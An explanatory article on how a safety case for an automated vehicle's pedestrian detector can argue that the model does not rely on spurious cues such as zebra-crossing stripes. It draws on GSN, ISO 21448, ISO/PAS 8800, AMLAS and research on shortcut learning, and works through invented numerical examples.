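# Arguing in a safety case that a perception model does not rely on spurious cues

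## What are safety cases and spurious cues?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) that standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require one. Car makers now need them for vehicles that steer and brake by themselves. These vehicles depend on perception models, neural networks that turn camera images or other sensor data into a description of the scene, such as a box around every pedestrian.

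A perception model can do well in tests by relying on a spurious cue, which is an input feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not part of what makes the label true, so the link can break in operation. For example, if most of the pedestrians in its training images walk on zebra crossings, the model may learn to detect pedestrians partly by the stripes, and then miss someone who crosses where there are none. A model relies on a cue if its output changes when the cue changes and everything that determines the correct answer stays the same. A detector that reports a person on stripes but misses the same person on bare asphalt therefore relies on the stripes.

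### An argument tree for a pedestrian detector

Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines a goal as a claim, a strategy as a description of how sub-goals support a goal, and a solution as a reference to an item of evidence. A context element limits the scope of a claim. An assumption is "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement" that the argument needs.

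A much simplified case for an invented pedestrian detector could run as follows:

- Goal G1: The pedestrian detector is acceptably safe as part of the automatic braking of vehicle V.
- Context C1, attached to G1: V drives itself on city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and under street lighting, in dry weather or light rain.
- Strategy S1, under G1: Argue over each way in which the detector could contribute to a collision.
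- Assumption A1, attached to S1: The hazard analysis has found all of those ways.
- Goal G2, under S1: In single camera frames, the detector misses at most 3% of the pedestrians within braking distance.
- Solution Sn1, under G2: Test results on 10,000 labelled pedestrians from images that the developers kept out of training.
- Goal G3, under S1: The detector does not rely on spurious cues.

An author who places G2 and G3 beneath G1 asserts that the two together are enough to establish G1, in the context C1 and provided that A1 is true. A reviewer can challenge any part of this, for example by arguing that 3% is too many or that the hazard analysis overlooked something. Drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, as SCSC explicitly states, but it does show reviewers what they can challenge.

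G3 has no argument or evidence under it, which GSN marks with a hollow diamond at the foot of the box. Sn1 is not enough to also support G3. It shows that the detector does well on images it was not trained on, but because of how training works, this does not imply that the detector has learned what a pedestrian looks like.

### The standards and their vocabulary

ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle standard for functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI components. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from the University of York for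 building a machine-learning component's safety case alongside the component.

A detector that relies on stripes falls under ISO 21448 because its camera works and its code runs as written, but it has learned the wrong rule. No checklist exists for this kind of fault. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), does not set detailed requirements for every use of AI because, according to its introduction, the uses differ too much and the technology changes too fast. It instead offers principles for an assurance argument specific to each project, so much depends on the quality of that argument.

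ISO 21448 also supplies most of the vocabulary. ISO (2022) defines the operational design domain (ODD), which C1 describes in the tree above, as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming of the specification or of technical performance that can contribute to hazardous behaviour. A triggering condition is the circumstance in a driving scenario that activates the insufficiency. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes because it mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead. The insufficiency is the poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle in that place. An acceptance criterion states what counts as the absence of unreasonable risk, for instance no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres.

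In these terms, reliance on stripes is the insufficiency, and a person stepping out between parked cars, far from any crossing, is the triggering condition. The developers cannot dismiss this case as outside the design, because the ODD in C1 includes streets without crossings. The reliance does not always lead to harm, however, since the vehicle may also carry a radar that detects the person. ISO therefore distinguishes an output insufficiency, which is a wrong output from one element, from hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. The reliance is only a "potential" functional insufficiency until someone establishes that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour.

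### How training produces reliance

Supervised training, as Paterson and colleagues set it out, starts from n labelled examples. For a pedestrian detector, simplified, each input $x_i$ is a patch of a camera image, and the label $y_i$ is 1 if the patch shows a pedestrian and 0 if it does not. The training procedure adjusts the parameters of a function h so as to make the average loss small:

$$L(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big)$$

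Here ℓ measures how far the output is from the label. The formula does not separate the pixels of the person from the pixels of the road, so the model can lower the loss by using any feature that helps predict the label.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 80% of the pedestrian patches in the data contain stripes, and 10% of the other patches do. The usual losses are lowest when h(x) equals the actual share of pedestrians among patches that look like x. Suppose also that a dim figure at dusk, judged by shape alone, is equally likely to be a person or a post. If shape and stripes are independent given the label, the odds of a person are 0.8/0.1, or 8 to 1, on a crossing and 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22 to 1, on bare asphalt. The best-fitting model therefore scores the figure at 89% on the crossing and 18% on the asphalt. With a threshold of 50%, it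 detects a person on the crossing but misses the same person on the asphalt.

This result follows from applying the training formula correctly. A test set from the same source contains the same 80% and 10%, so a model that ignored the stripes would score worse on it.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. One of its examples is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach. Another is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans partly by identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the picture.

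In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but when the shapes were moved around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original images equally well: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). As long as the test images share the training images' layout, test scores cannot show which rule the network learned. More data of the same sort does not solve the problem, because, as Geirhos and colleagues observe, large and varied real-world datasets still usually contain many shortcut opportunities.

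*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) added an important complication for safety cases. In the dusk example, the stripes carry information that the figure lacks, so the model with the best test score has to use them. The paper calls this a structural failure, a conflict between the test score and the behaviour one wants. But if the figures are all sharp and well lit, a rule based on the body alone can score the same as one that also uses the stripes, and the data give no basis for choosing between them. A training pipeline is underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good scores on held-out data. Which model it returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

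They checked this on production-grade pipelines for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They varied only choices that did not affect the ordinary test score, such as the seed, and then ran stress tests, which test a model on specially chosen inputs. The stress-test results differed between models in every application, and models that differed only in their seed could encode different shortcuts. In the argument tree, evidence that one trained detector ignores the stripes therefore does not automatically apply to the next version, even if the data, the code and the score on Sn1 are the same.

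### Reliance in current models

Detectors have improved since 2020, but they still depend on an object's surroundings. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors, including the recent YOLO26M and RF-DETR, on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. In one experiment, they took images with a single object and replaced the background with a natural scene that contained no other detectable object. Missed objects rose by 90% for the least affected detector and by 227% for the most affected. False alarms fell, so the detectors were mainly failing to report objects rather than reporting wrong ones. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only part of the loss, because the detector often no longer proposed any box that fitted the object.

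Average precision, the usual single-number score for detectors, barely reflected the increase in misses, which is what matters for a braking system. Faster R-CNN, an older design, was the detector with 227% more misses, but it kept about 89% of its average precision over the whole range of backgrounds. The contrast may be partly arithmetic, because if a detector misses few objects to begin with, three times as many misses is still a modest share of all objects.

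Changing the blending method left the trends in place, which suggests that clumsy cutting and pasting does not explain the result. Zlotnikov and colleagues also sorted some 36,000 objects in unedited photographs by how often that kind of object occurs in that kind of scene. Misses were 29 to 66% more frequent in the least typical fifth than in the middle fifth. This effect is milder than the one in the edited images, and the comparison is less controlled, since an object in an unusual place may also be smaller or half hidden. Misses were also 8 to 23% more frequent in the most typical fifth than in the middle fifth, which does not fit the idea that familiar surroundings always help.

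A similar problem occurs in driving software. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined SparseDrive, a model that goes from sensor data directly to a planned path. They deleted one road user at a time from the model's internal representation and measured how far the path moved. They counted a road user as relevant if its speed, position and type meant it could physically affect the vehicle. Relevant road users moved the path 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones on average, but in individual frames an irrelevant road user could move it as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant ones changed the standard measures of error by less than 0.1 m. The finding depends on the geometric rule for relevance, and a careful driver may well slow down for a cyclist who is not yet in the way. However, the insensitivity of the error measures is hard to dispute.

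Newer driving models that also reason in words may still rely on spurious cues. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes shortcut learning as an open challenge and cites a benchmark on which a model's accuracy on causal questions was uncorrelated with the accuracy of its predicted path.

### Why accuracy does not expose the zebra-crossing detector

The detector in the argument tree is invented, but a related model has shown a similar fault. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) reports a failure in which two people were waiting to cross a street that had no crosswalk, traffic light or sign. The full model gave them low scores for intending to cross because it found none of this infrastructure. This is a single example from a different task. A crosswalk is fair evidence about what a person will do next, but it has no bearing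 on whether the thing in the image is a person.

Suppose now that of the 10,000 pedestrians in Sn1, 8,000 are on zebra crossings and 2,000 are elsewhere. The detector misses 1% of those on crossings and 11% of the others:

| Where the pedestrian is | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a crossing | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| Elsewhere | 2,000 | 220 | 11% |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

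The overall miss rate is 3%, so G2 holds on this test set. A detector that missed 3% of pedestrians everywhere would produce the same figure. In a district where 40% of pedestrians cross away from the stripes, that detector would still miss 3%, but the detector in the table misses 5%, and its misses are concentrated where drivers least expect pedestrians.

Splitting the test results by whether there are stripes is worth doing because it would reveal the gap between 1% and 11%, but it would not show what causes the gap. People who cross away from the stripes are more likely to come out from behind a parked van, so a detector could miss more of them even if it did not use road markings.

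The split also depends on someone having thought of stripes. Stripes are a listed cue, one that the safety team has named and can test for. An unlisted cue is one that nobody has thought of, and it can be unlike anything a person would write down. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add thousands of strange objects to street photographs, then ran detectors that search for whatever a text prompt describes. Whether a detector missed an object depended more on its location than on what it was, and the same few scenes repeatedly produced misses. Location may stand in for something else, such as lighting or road texture. If so, breaking down the test results by location would still not identify the cue.

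## What exactly should a claim about spurious cues say?

Goal G3 in the argument tree, "The detector does not rely on spurious cues", is too loose for anyone to confirm or refute. It contains no list of cues and no limit on their influence, and it has no connection to the miss rate in G2. A safety team could replace it with one of four more definite claims. The first three run from the strongest to the weakest, and the fourth stands apart from that order:

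| Claim | Wording for the pedestrian detector | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No-cue claim | The detector uses no spurious cue. | One spurious cue that changes the output, whether or not anyone had listed it |
| Invariance claim | Anywhere in the ODD, changing a listed cue leaves the output the same. | One pair of scenes in the ODD that differ only in a listed cue and get different outputs |
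| Bounded-effect claim | Across the ODD, changing a listed cue raises the miss rate by at most a stated amount. | An estimate of the increase that lies reliably above that amount |
| Subgroup claim | The detector meets its miss-rate target among pedestrians away from crossings. | A miss rate in that group that lies reliably above the target |

The no-cue claim implies the invariance claim, which implies the bounded-effect claim with a bound of zero. None of these claims implies the subgroup claim, because it concerns the model's results rather than what the model relies on. For example, a detector that ignores stripes can still miss people partly hidden by parked vans.

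Testing can refute the claim that a model relies on no spurious cues by finding a single one, but it cannot confirm the claim, because a team can only test for cues it has thought of. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) mentions cues as varied as image textures, background artefacts, rare words in text and clinical heuristics in medical data. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that it is hard to tell a robust model from one that is "right for the wrong reasons", and hard to find out which cues a model uses without labels for those cues.

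The other three claims avoid this problem because they cover only listed cues. Supporting them still requires labels showing which images contain the cue, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls prior access to such labels a common but unrealistic assumption. The assumption is realistic enough for zebra crossings, since a street map could supply most of the labels, but much less realistic for a patch of road texture.

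### Invariance as a formal property

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, supply a definition for the invariance claim. Let X be the image, f the model and Z the cue, with Z = 1 if there are stripes and Z = 0 if there are none. X(z) is the image that the camera would have recorded if the cue had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

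$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

almost everywhere, which means that any exceptions together have probability zero.

"Everything else" should include the person and their place and posture, so that the claim concerns the paint alone. If a city removed a crossing, some pedestrians would wait at the kerb or walk elsewhere, and the correct answer would change.

The claim must also define the output, because a detector's score shifts slightly whenever a pixel changes, and a claim that the score stays exactly the same would fail at once. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, call a detection safe if the predicted box strictly contains the pedestrian's labelled box. They show that the usual overlap score can rank a box that cuts off part of the person above a larger box that covers the whole person. If f(X)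 is 1 for a safe detection and 0 otherwise, a box that only grows when the stripes disappear does not refute the claim.

Counterfactual invariance must hold for every image, so it is stricter than equal miss rates. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) construct a variable that equals 1 half of the time whatever the value of another variable, Z, yet flips in every case when Z flips. Comparing averages would therefore show no effect. They prove that no set of statistical independences in the data, such as the output being unrelated to the cue, limits how often the output would stay the same if the cue changed.

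A version of that argument applies to the detector. Suppose it misses 3% of pedestrians on crossings and 3% elsewhere, and the two groups are otherwise alike. The pedestrians it misses without stripes may be the same ones it would miss with stripes, so that the stripes have no effect. They may also be entirely different people, so that adding or removing stripes would change the result for 6% of pedestrians. Equal miss rates are compatible with both. The effect can't exceed 6% because that is the sum of the two miss rates, and this limit doesn't depend on the rates being equal. The lower the miss rates in both groups, the fewer pedestrians can be affected by the detector's reliance on stripes.

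Strict invariance can also be the wrong requirement. A person in dark trousers stands out against white paint at dusk and blends into asphalt. This contrast depends on both the person and the paint, and an invariant detector would have to ignore it. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant model excludes information of this kind even when it is useful in every setting. They call an association purely spurious if the part of the input that the cue affects adds no information about the label once the cue and the rest of the input are known. In that case, and under some further conditions, the best invariant model also has the best worst-case performance across settings. The dark-trousers example doesn't meet the condition for a purely spurious association, so a detector could fail the invariance claim just because it detects people better where the contrast is higher.

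### How the claims fit into a safety contract

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the safety requirement on a machine-learning system as a contract:

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i))$$

The system's output M_S(i) must meet the guarantee G for every input i that meets the assumptions A. For the pedestrian detector, A could be that the scene lies within the ODD and contains a pedestrian within braking distance. G could then be that a predicted box contains this pedestrian.

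Nobody can check every input, and no detector is perfect, so Burton also gives a probabilistic acceptance criterion:

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\wedge G(i,M_S(i))} P_{ODD}(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P_{ODD}(i)} \ge AC$$

P_ODD(i) is the probability of meeting input i in operation. The fraction is the probability that the guarantee holds given that the assumptions hold, and AC is the lowest acceptable value of that probability. A miss-rate target of 1.5% corresponds to AC = 0.985. Burton warns that nobody can fully characterise P_ODD for something as complex as automated driving, so in practice teams use the failure rate measured on a sample instead.

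The subgroup claim fits this scheme without changes. The team narrows A to scenes away from crossings, keeps G, and applies the criterion again. Burton explicitly allows guarantees about how errors are distributed, for example equally across classes of input.

The bounded-effect claim helps with the uncertainty in P_ODD. Suppose the detector misses 1% of people on crossings, and removing the stripes adds at most half a percentage point. If people elsewhere are no harder to see, the miss rate is at most 1.5% in any city, so the team does not need to know what share of pedestrians use crossings.

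The invariance claim does not fit, because G applies to one input and its output, while invariance compares two inputs and their outputs. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, treat global robustness and fairness as 2-safety properties, meaning that it takes a pair of runs to violate them. They place two copies of the network side by side and verify the pair as one system. They also relax the requirement so that the two outputs must agree only if the network's confidence in at least one of them exceeds a threshold κ.

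That threshold matters a great deal for the zebra-crossing detector. The best-fitting model in the earlier dusk example gave a dim figure an 89% chance of being a person when it was on a crossing and 18% when it was on bare asphalt, or 82% confidence that nobody was there. This pair violates the relaxed property with κ = 0.8 but not with κ = 0.9. A team that chose 0.9 would have excluded the poorly lit figures for which the stripes make the most difference.

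Neither the no-cue claim nor the invariance claim can replace a performance target, because a detector that never reports anyone satisfies both claims but misses everybody. Such a detector is a constant function, and Fawkes and Evans show that if the cue affects every variable in the input and all the variables are discrete, then in almost all causal models only constant functions are invariant.

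### When the average meets the target and the subgroup does not

Suppose that 4% of the pedestrians whom the vehicle meets are away from a crossing, and that the detector misses 1% of people at crossings and 6% elsewhere. The overall miss rate is

$$0.96 \times 1\% + 0.04 \times 6\% = 1.2\%$$

so the detector meets a target of 1.5%. Among 10,000 pedestrians it misses 120, and 24 of these are among the 400 who are away from crossings. In other words, 4% of the encounters cause 20% of the misses. The overall target would even tolerate a miss rate of 13.5% in the small group.

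The subgroup claim fails because the model misses 6% of people away from crossings, and the limit is 1.5%. The claim is also hard to support. If a team tests the model on 400 of these people, the model can miss at most one for the team to be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1.5%.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026), which studies AI agents that pick the wrong software tool because of a misleading cue, measures reliance by subtracting the average error from the error in the worst group. Here that gives 4.8 percentage points, but this gap includes the effect of the parked vans as well as the stripes. Suppose the team could add stripes under the 400 people without changing anything else, and the misses fell from 24 to 10. The lack of stripes would then account for 14 misses, or 3.5 points, and the bounded-effect claim would concern only these. The other 10 misses are 2.5% of the group,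 so the subgroup claim would fail even if the detector did not rely on stripes.

A subgroup claim should count encounters, not frames, because a pedestrian appears in many frames and the misses may not be independent. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) assumes that misses in different images are independent when it derives a limit on misses per image from a system-level safety requirement. Suppose that the vehicle fails to brake only if the detector misses a person in three successive frames. At a miss rate of 6% per frame, independence gives a failure in about one of 4,600 encounters. But a person on bare asphalt is likely to be there in all three frames. If the lack of stripes causes the misses, they will tend to occur together, and the failure rate could approach 6%, or one encounter in 17. Burton's example of a criterion similarly requires the correct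 detection of each pedestrian within any sequence of N images.

Finally, the claim should specify which type of error it covers. Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector lists spurious correlations in the training data as a cause of false positives. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, likewise calls a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make the model predict a class when no object of that class is present. A claim limited to such errors would cover a detector that reports pedestrians on an empty crossing, but not one that misses a person on bare asphalt.

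### When context is legitimate evidence

All of this assumes that stripes are a spurious cue. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition of "spurious". The others used practical criteria. In 126 papers a correlation was spurious if it did not generalise to new data, in 104 if it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 if it caused harm, and in 53 if a human would not use it, with some papers counted more than once.

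Stripes are spurious by some of these standards but not by others. They are irrelevant to whether a shape is a person, and relying on them does harm when someone crosses elsewhere. Yet human drivers look for pedestrians at crossings, and the correlation may generalise well to other city centres. Bell and Wang also point out that a non-causal link can be stable and useful, like the one between tides and moonlight, which both depend on the moon. No correlation holds under every conceivable distribution, so requiring complete generality would make every correlation spurious. The ODD is a more sensible limit for a safety case. The link between stripes and pedestrians does not always hold within the ODD in C1, so stripes count as a spurious cue there.

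There are still good reasons to use context. According to the literature review *Context in object detection* (2025), context helps where edges and corners are not enough to identify an object, for instance because something hides part of it. *Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians in Road Scenes using Human-like Reasoning* (Melo, Martín and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that estimates whether a scene contains a pedestrian whom the camera may not see at all. The system applies Bayes' rule to facts about the scene, such as a zebra crossing, roadside vegetation, and a nearby car that is slowing down with its brake lights on. It reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.91, although the test set had only 17 clips. The behaviour of other vehicles was more informative than crossings, which were weak evidence by themselves and more common in scenes without pedestrians.

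The way a system combines context with appearance matters. King, Leeds and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, tried two methods on photographs of partly hidden groceries. Choosing a detector trained for the type of scene raised recall from 70.3% to 85.5%. Multiplying the detector's score for each object by how often that object occurs in that scene raised recall by less than a percentage point. Their data contain no cartons of orange juice in cupboards, so the second method multiplies that score by zero and can never recognise a carton there, however clearly visible it is. A pedestrian detector that did the same for people on bare asphalt would miss all of them, which could be fatal.

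A reasonable rule is that context may add detections, but the detector must meet its target without it. If the model's scores for the dusk figure, 89% on the crossing and 18% on bare asphalt, are accurate, they are reasonable, since a dim shape on a crossing is more likely to be a person. The harm comes from the 50% threshold, which turns the lower score into a miss. A threshold of 15% would detect the figure in both places, even though the scores would still depend on the stripes. It would also cause false alarms, because 82% of such figures on bare asphalt are posts, and a car that brakes for most of them is not safe either. If there would be too many false alarms, the system needs better evidence about the figure itself, for example from radar.

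### A crossing rule that nobody trained

A vehicle's dependence on crossings can also come from its design. In March 2018, a test car with a driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, and there was no crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and discarded the record of her movement with each switch.

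The software predicted paths partly from a typical goal for each class of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from their observed movement while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, as designed, suppressed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while looking at a phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

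The system made no allowance for jaywalkers because of a design decision, not a learned cue. The NTSB's technical description places the crosswalk rule in path prediction, and the NTSB found that the system could detect and identify pedestrians, although one sentence in its account attributes the failure to classify the woman to the absence of a crosswalk. After the crash, Uber changed the design so that the system could assign any pedestrian the goal of crossing.

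The case shows how narrow G3 is. A detector whose output does not depend on stripes satisfies G3, even if the vehicle's planner is designed for people crossing only at crossings. Burton's contract is somewhat broader, because M_S includes the processing after the trained model, but it need not include the planner. A subgroup claim about the whole vehicle, that it brakes in time for pedestrians away from crossings, would have covered the Tempe design whatever the source of the problem. Uber had reason to make such a claim, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally met people crossing midblock, and the operators' training covered jaywalkers.

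### A requirement or a defeater?

A safety team can make the claim a separate requirement, as G3 does, or treat reliance as a defeater, a stated reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses the term undercutting defeater for a flaw in the inference that lets the conclusion be false even when the premises are true. Reliance on stripes is mostly this kind of defeater, because the test results in Sn1 may be accurate and still poorly predict how the model performs on streets where fewer people use crossings.

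A requirement has a threshold, and the team can retest it for each version of the model. Retesting matters because, as D'Amour and colleagues found, retraining with a different random seed can produce a different shortcut. But a separate requirement may not match what safety requires. The detector that benefits from the contrast of dark trousers on white paint fails a strict version of G3 and may still be safe. A reviewer who sees the detector pass G3 for a dozen listed cues may also forget about the unlisted ones.

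A defeater keeps the doubt tied to the performance evidence, because the team has to explain why the doubt does not undermine G2. Good performance on pedestrians away from crossings would largely remove the doubt about stripes, even if the detector does use them. But a defeater is easier to dismiss without proper examination. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore recommends recording the rationale, severity and assumptions, such as whether the data are representative, especially when a team dismisses a defeater.

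The doubt that the detector may use some unlisted cue is the hardest to handle. Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim and every claim above it in the argument count as unsupported until the team has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. No finite set of tests can rule out an unlisted cue, so the team will eventually have to accept this doubt and justify doing so.

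A safety argument with no goal about spurious cues can still assume that there are no harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues translated one such argument, a short one about pedestrian detection, into formal logic. One premise was that whatever holds for the detector's behaviour on all the training data also holds throughout the ODD. They call this an extremely strong condition. The premise is false if a detector uses stripes to find everyone in the training images and then misses people on bare asphalt in operation.

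The most practical arrangement is probably to use requirements for the listed cues and a defeater for the rest. In the argument tree, G3 would give way to the following, with the 3% taken from G2 and the half-point limit invented for illustration:

- Goal G3.1: The detector misses at most 3% of the pedestrians within braking distance who are away from crossings.
- Goal G3.2: Removing the stripes from a scene, with everything else unchanged, raises the miss rate by at most half a percentage point.
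- Defeater D1, attached to the step from Sn1 to G2: The detector may owe its test score to a cue that nobody has listed and that is less common in operation.

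## How do AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 treat data relevance and completeness?

Goals G3.1 and G3.2 both concern zebra crossings, so they can enter a safety case only after someone has suspected that crossings are a spurious cue. The AMLAS data stage does not require developers to list suspected cues, and neither do the data requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, as a use case from the British Standards Institution (BSI) summarises them. The rules on data still matter, because a spurious cue usually starts as a pattern in the data. A team would find the crossings if it read the rules broadly, but could comply with a narrow reading without looking for such patterns.

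### The data stage of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes data as encoding the requirements on a model. Labelled examples replace a written rule for what a pedestrian looks like.

The data work is the third of the six AMLAS stages. It starts from the safety requirements on the model, which must cover both performance and robustness, meaning how well the model copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. The team then carries out four activities:

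1. Define the data requirements. The team specifies what the data must be like. It also writes a justification report, which argues that such data make it possible to develop a model that meets the safety requirements.
2. Generate the data. The team collects, preprocesses and augments samples, and logs its decisions. It produces development data for building the model, internal test data for comparing candidate models, and verification data for an independent final test.
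3. Validate the data. The team checks all three datasets against the requirements and justifies any discrepancy.
4. Build the argument. Its top goal is that the data are sufficient. One sub-goal is that the data requirements are adequate, and the other is that the data meet them, with separate evidence for each type of requirement.

The people who gather verification data should look for realistic ways the model may fail, and they must not share the samples with the developers. Otherwise the developers could produce a model that handles those particular images but fails on similar ones.

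The justification report supports a weaker claim than a reader might expect. Hawkins and colleagues concede that data alone cannot guarantee that a model meets its safety requirements. They ask only that the data make such a model possible. If H(D) is the set of models that training on dataset D could return, and R is the set of safety requirements, the report argues that

$$\exists\, h \in H(D):\; h \text{ satisfies } R$$

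Safety depends on the specific model that training produced. D'Amour and colleagues found that one pipeline can produce models with equal test scores but different shortcuts. In AMLAS, evidence about the chosen model has to come from the later learning and verification stages.

### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

AMLAS has four types of data requirement, which go back to a survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. The definitions in the 2021 guidance differ slightly from those that Paterson and colleagues gave in 2025:

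| Criterion | Hawkins and colleagues, 2021 | Paterson and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How far the data must match the intended operating domain | How far the data represent the operating environment and the architecture of the system |
| Completeness | How far the data cover a set of measurable dimensions of the operating domain | How far all identified features of concern are present in the samples, for all classes |
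| Accuracy | How well the samples and their labels reflect the ground truth | How far variations in gathering, preprocessing and labelling can affect the safety requirements |
| Balance | How the samples are distributed, by class and by other features | How many samples there are of each class |

Requiring relevant data can exclude some spurious cues. The 2021 AMLAS guidance gives the example of a diagnostic model for UK hospitals, whose data must represent the types of X-ray machine used there. This excludes image artefacts that come only from machines not used in the UK, but it doesn't exclude artefacts from UK machines. If one UK hospital treats most of the pneumonia cases and has its own type of machine, traces of that machine predict pneumonia even though all of the images are relevant.

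Accuracy has less to do with spurious cues, because every label in a dataset can be correct even if most of the pedestrians are standing on crosswalk stripes. Accurate labels still matter. Hawkins and colleagues cite a retinal-scan model whose errors fell by 30%, in relative terms, when specialists resolved their disagreements by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

The 2021 guidance comes closest to the zebra-crossing problem in an example about JAAD, a public dataset of pedestrians. JAAD covers many poses and has extensive labels, but includes only a limited range of crossing types. Hawkins and colleagues say that a team may have to justify why such data are relevant to the intended deployment. Because they treat this as a question of relevance, a team could respond by adding more types of crossing. The training data would then include zebra crossings and signal-controlled crossings,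 but perhaps still very few pedestrians on unmarked road.

Their own example safety requirement has a similar gap. It requires a vehicle 50 metres from a crossing to identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing. A team that derived all its data requirements from this sentence would have no reason to collect data on pedestrians anywhere else. This gap is acceptable if another requirement covers the rest of the street, as G3.1 does in the argument tree.

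### What a completeness check counts

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate completeness with a model that sorts road signs into 43 classes. They divide the time of day into seven periods, the weather into seven kinds, and occlusion, which is the share of the sign that something hides, into eight levels from 0 to 70%. The number of combinations is

$$43 \times 7 \times 7 \times 8 = 16{,}856$$

Validation should find the combinations that have no samples, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. According to the guidance, "for most practical systems completeness is not possible", so the team has to show where the gaps are and why they do not undermine the system's safety.

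This kind of check reveals gaps only along dimensions someone has chosen. The example has no dimension for what lies behind or around the sign. A team could add some, but each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations, and ten of them would raise it to more than 17 million.

Counting combinations also says nothing about proportions. Suppose that the pedestrian detector's team does add stripes as a dimension, and that its development data look like this:

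| Image patches | With stripes | Without stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| No pedestrian | 1,000 | 9,000 |

No cell is empty, so the data are complete with respect to stripes. Each class has 10,000 patches, so the data are also balanced by the 2025 definition. But in the dusk example, these same proportions, 80% and 10%, made the best-fitting model rely on the stripes.

Under an earlier definition from York, this dataset would have counted as incomplete. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson write in *Sufficiency of training data*, an undated web page, that completeness concerns whether "suitable distributions and combinations of features are present". Their example of an incomplete dataset is a set of animal pictures with an inappropriate correlation between the background and the type of animal. The table above shows the same problem, with pedestrians in place of animals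 and stripes in place of the background.

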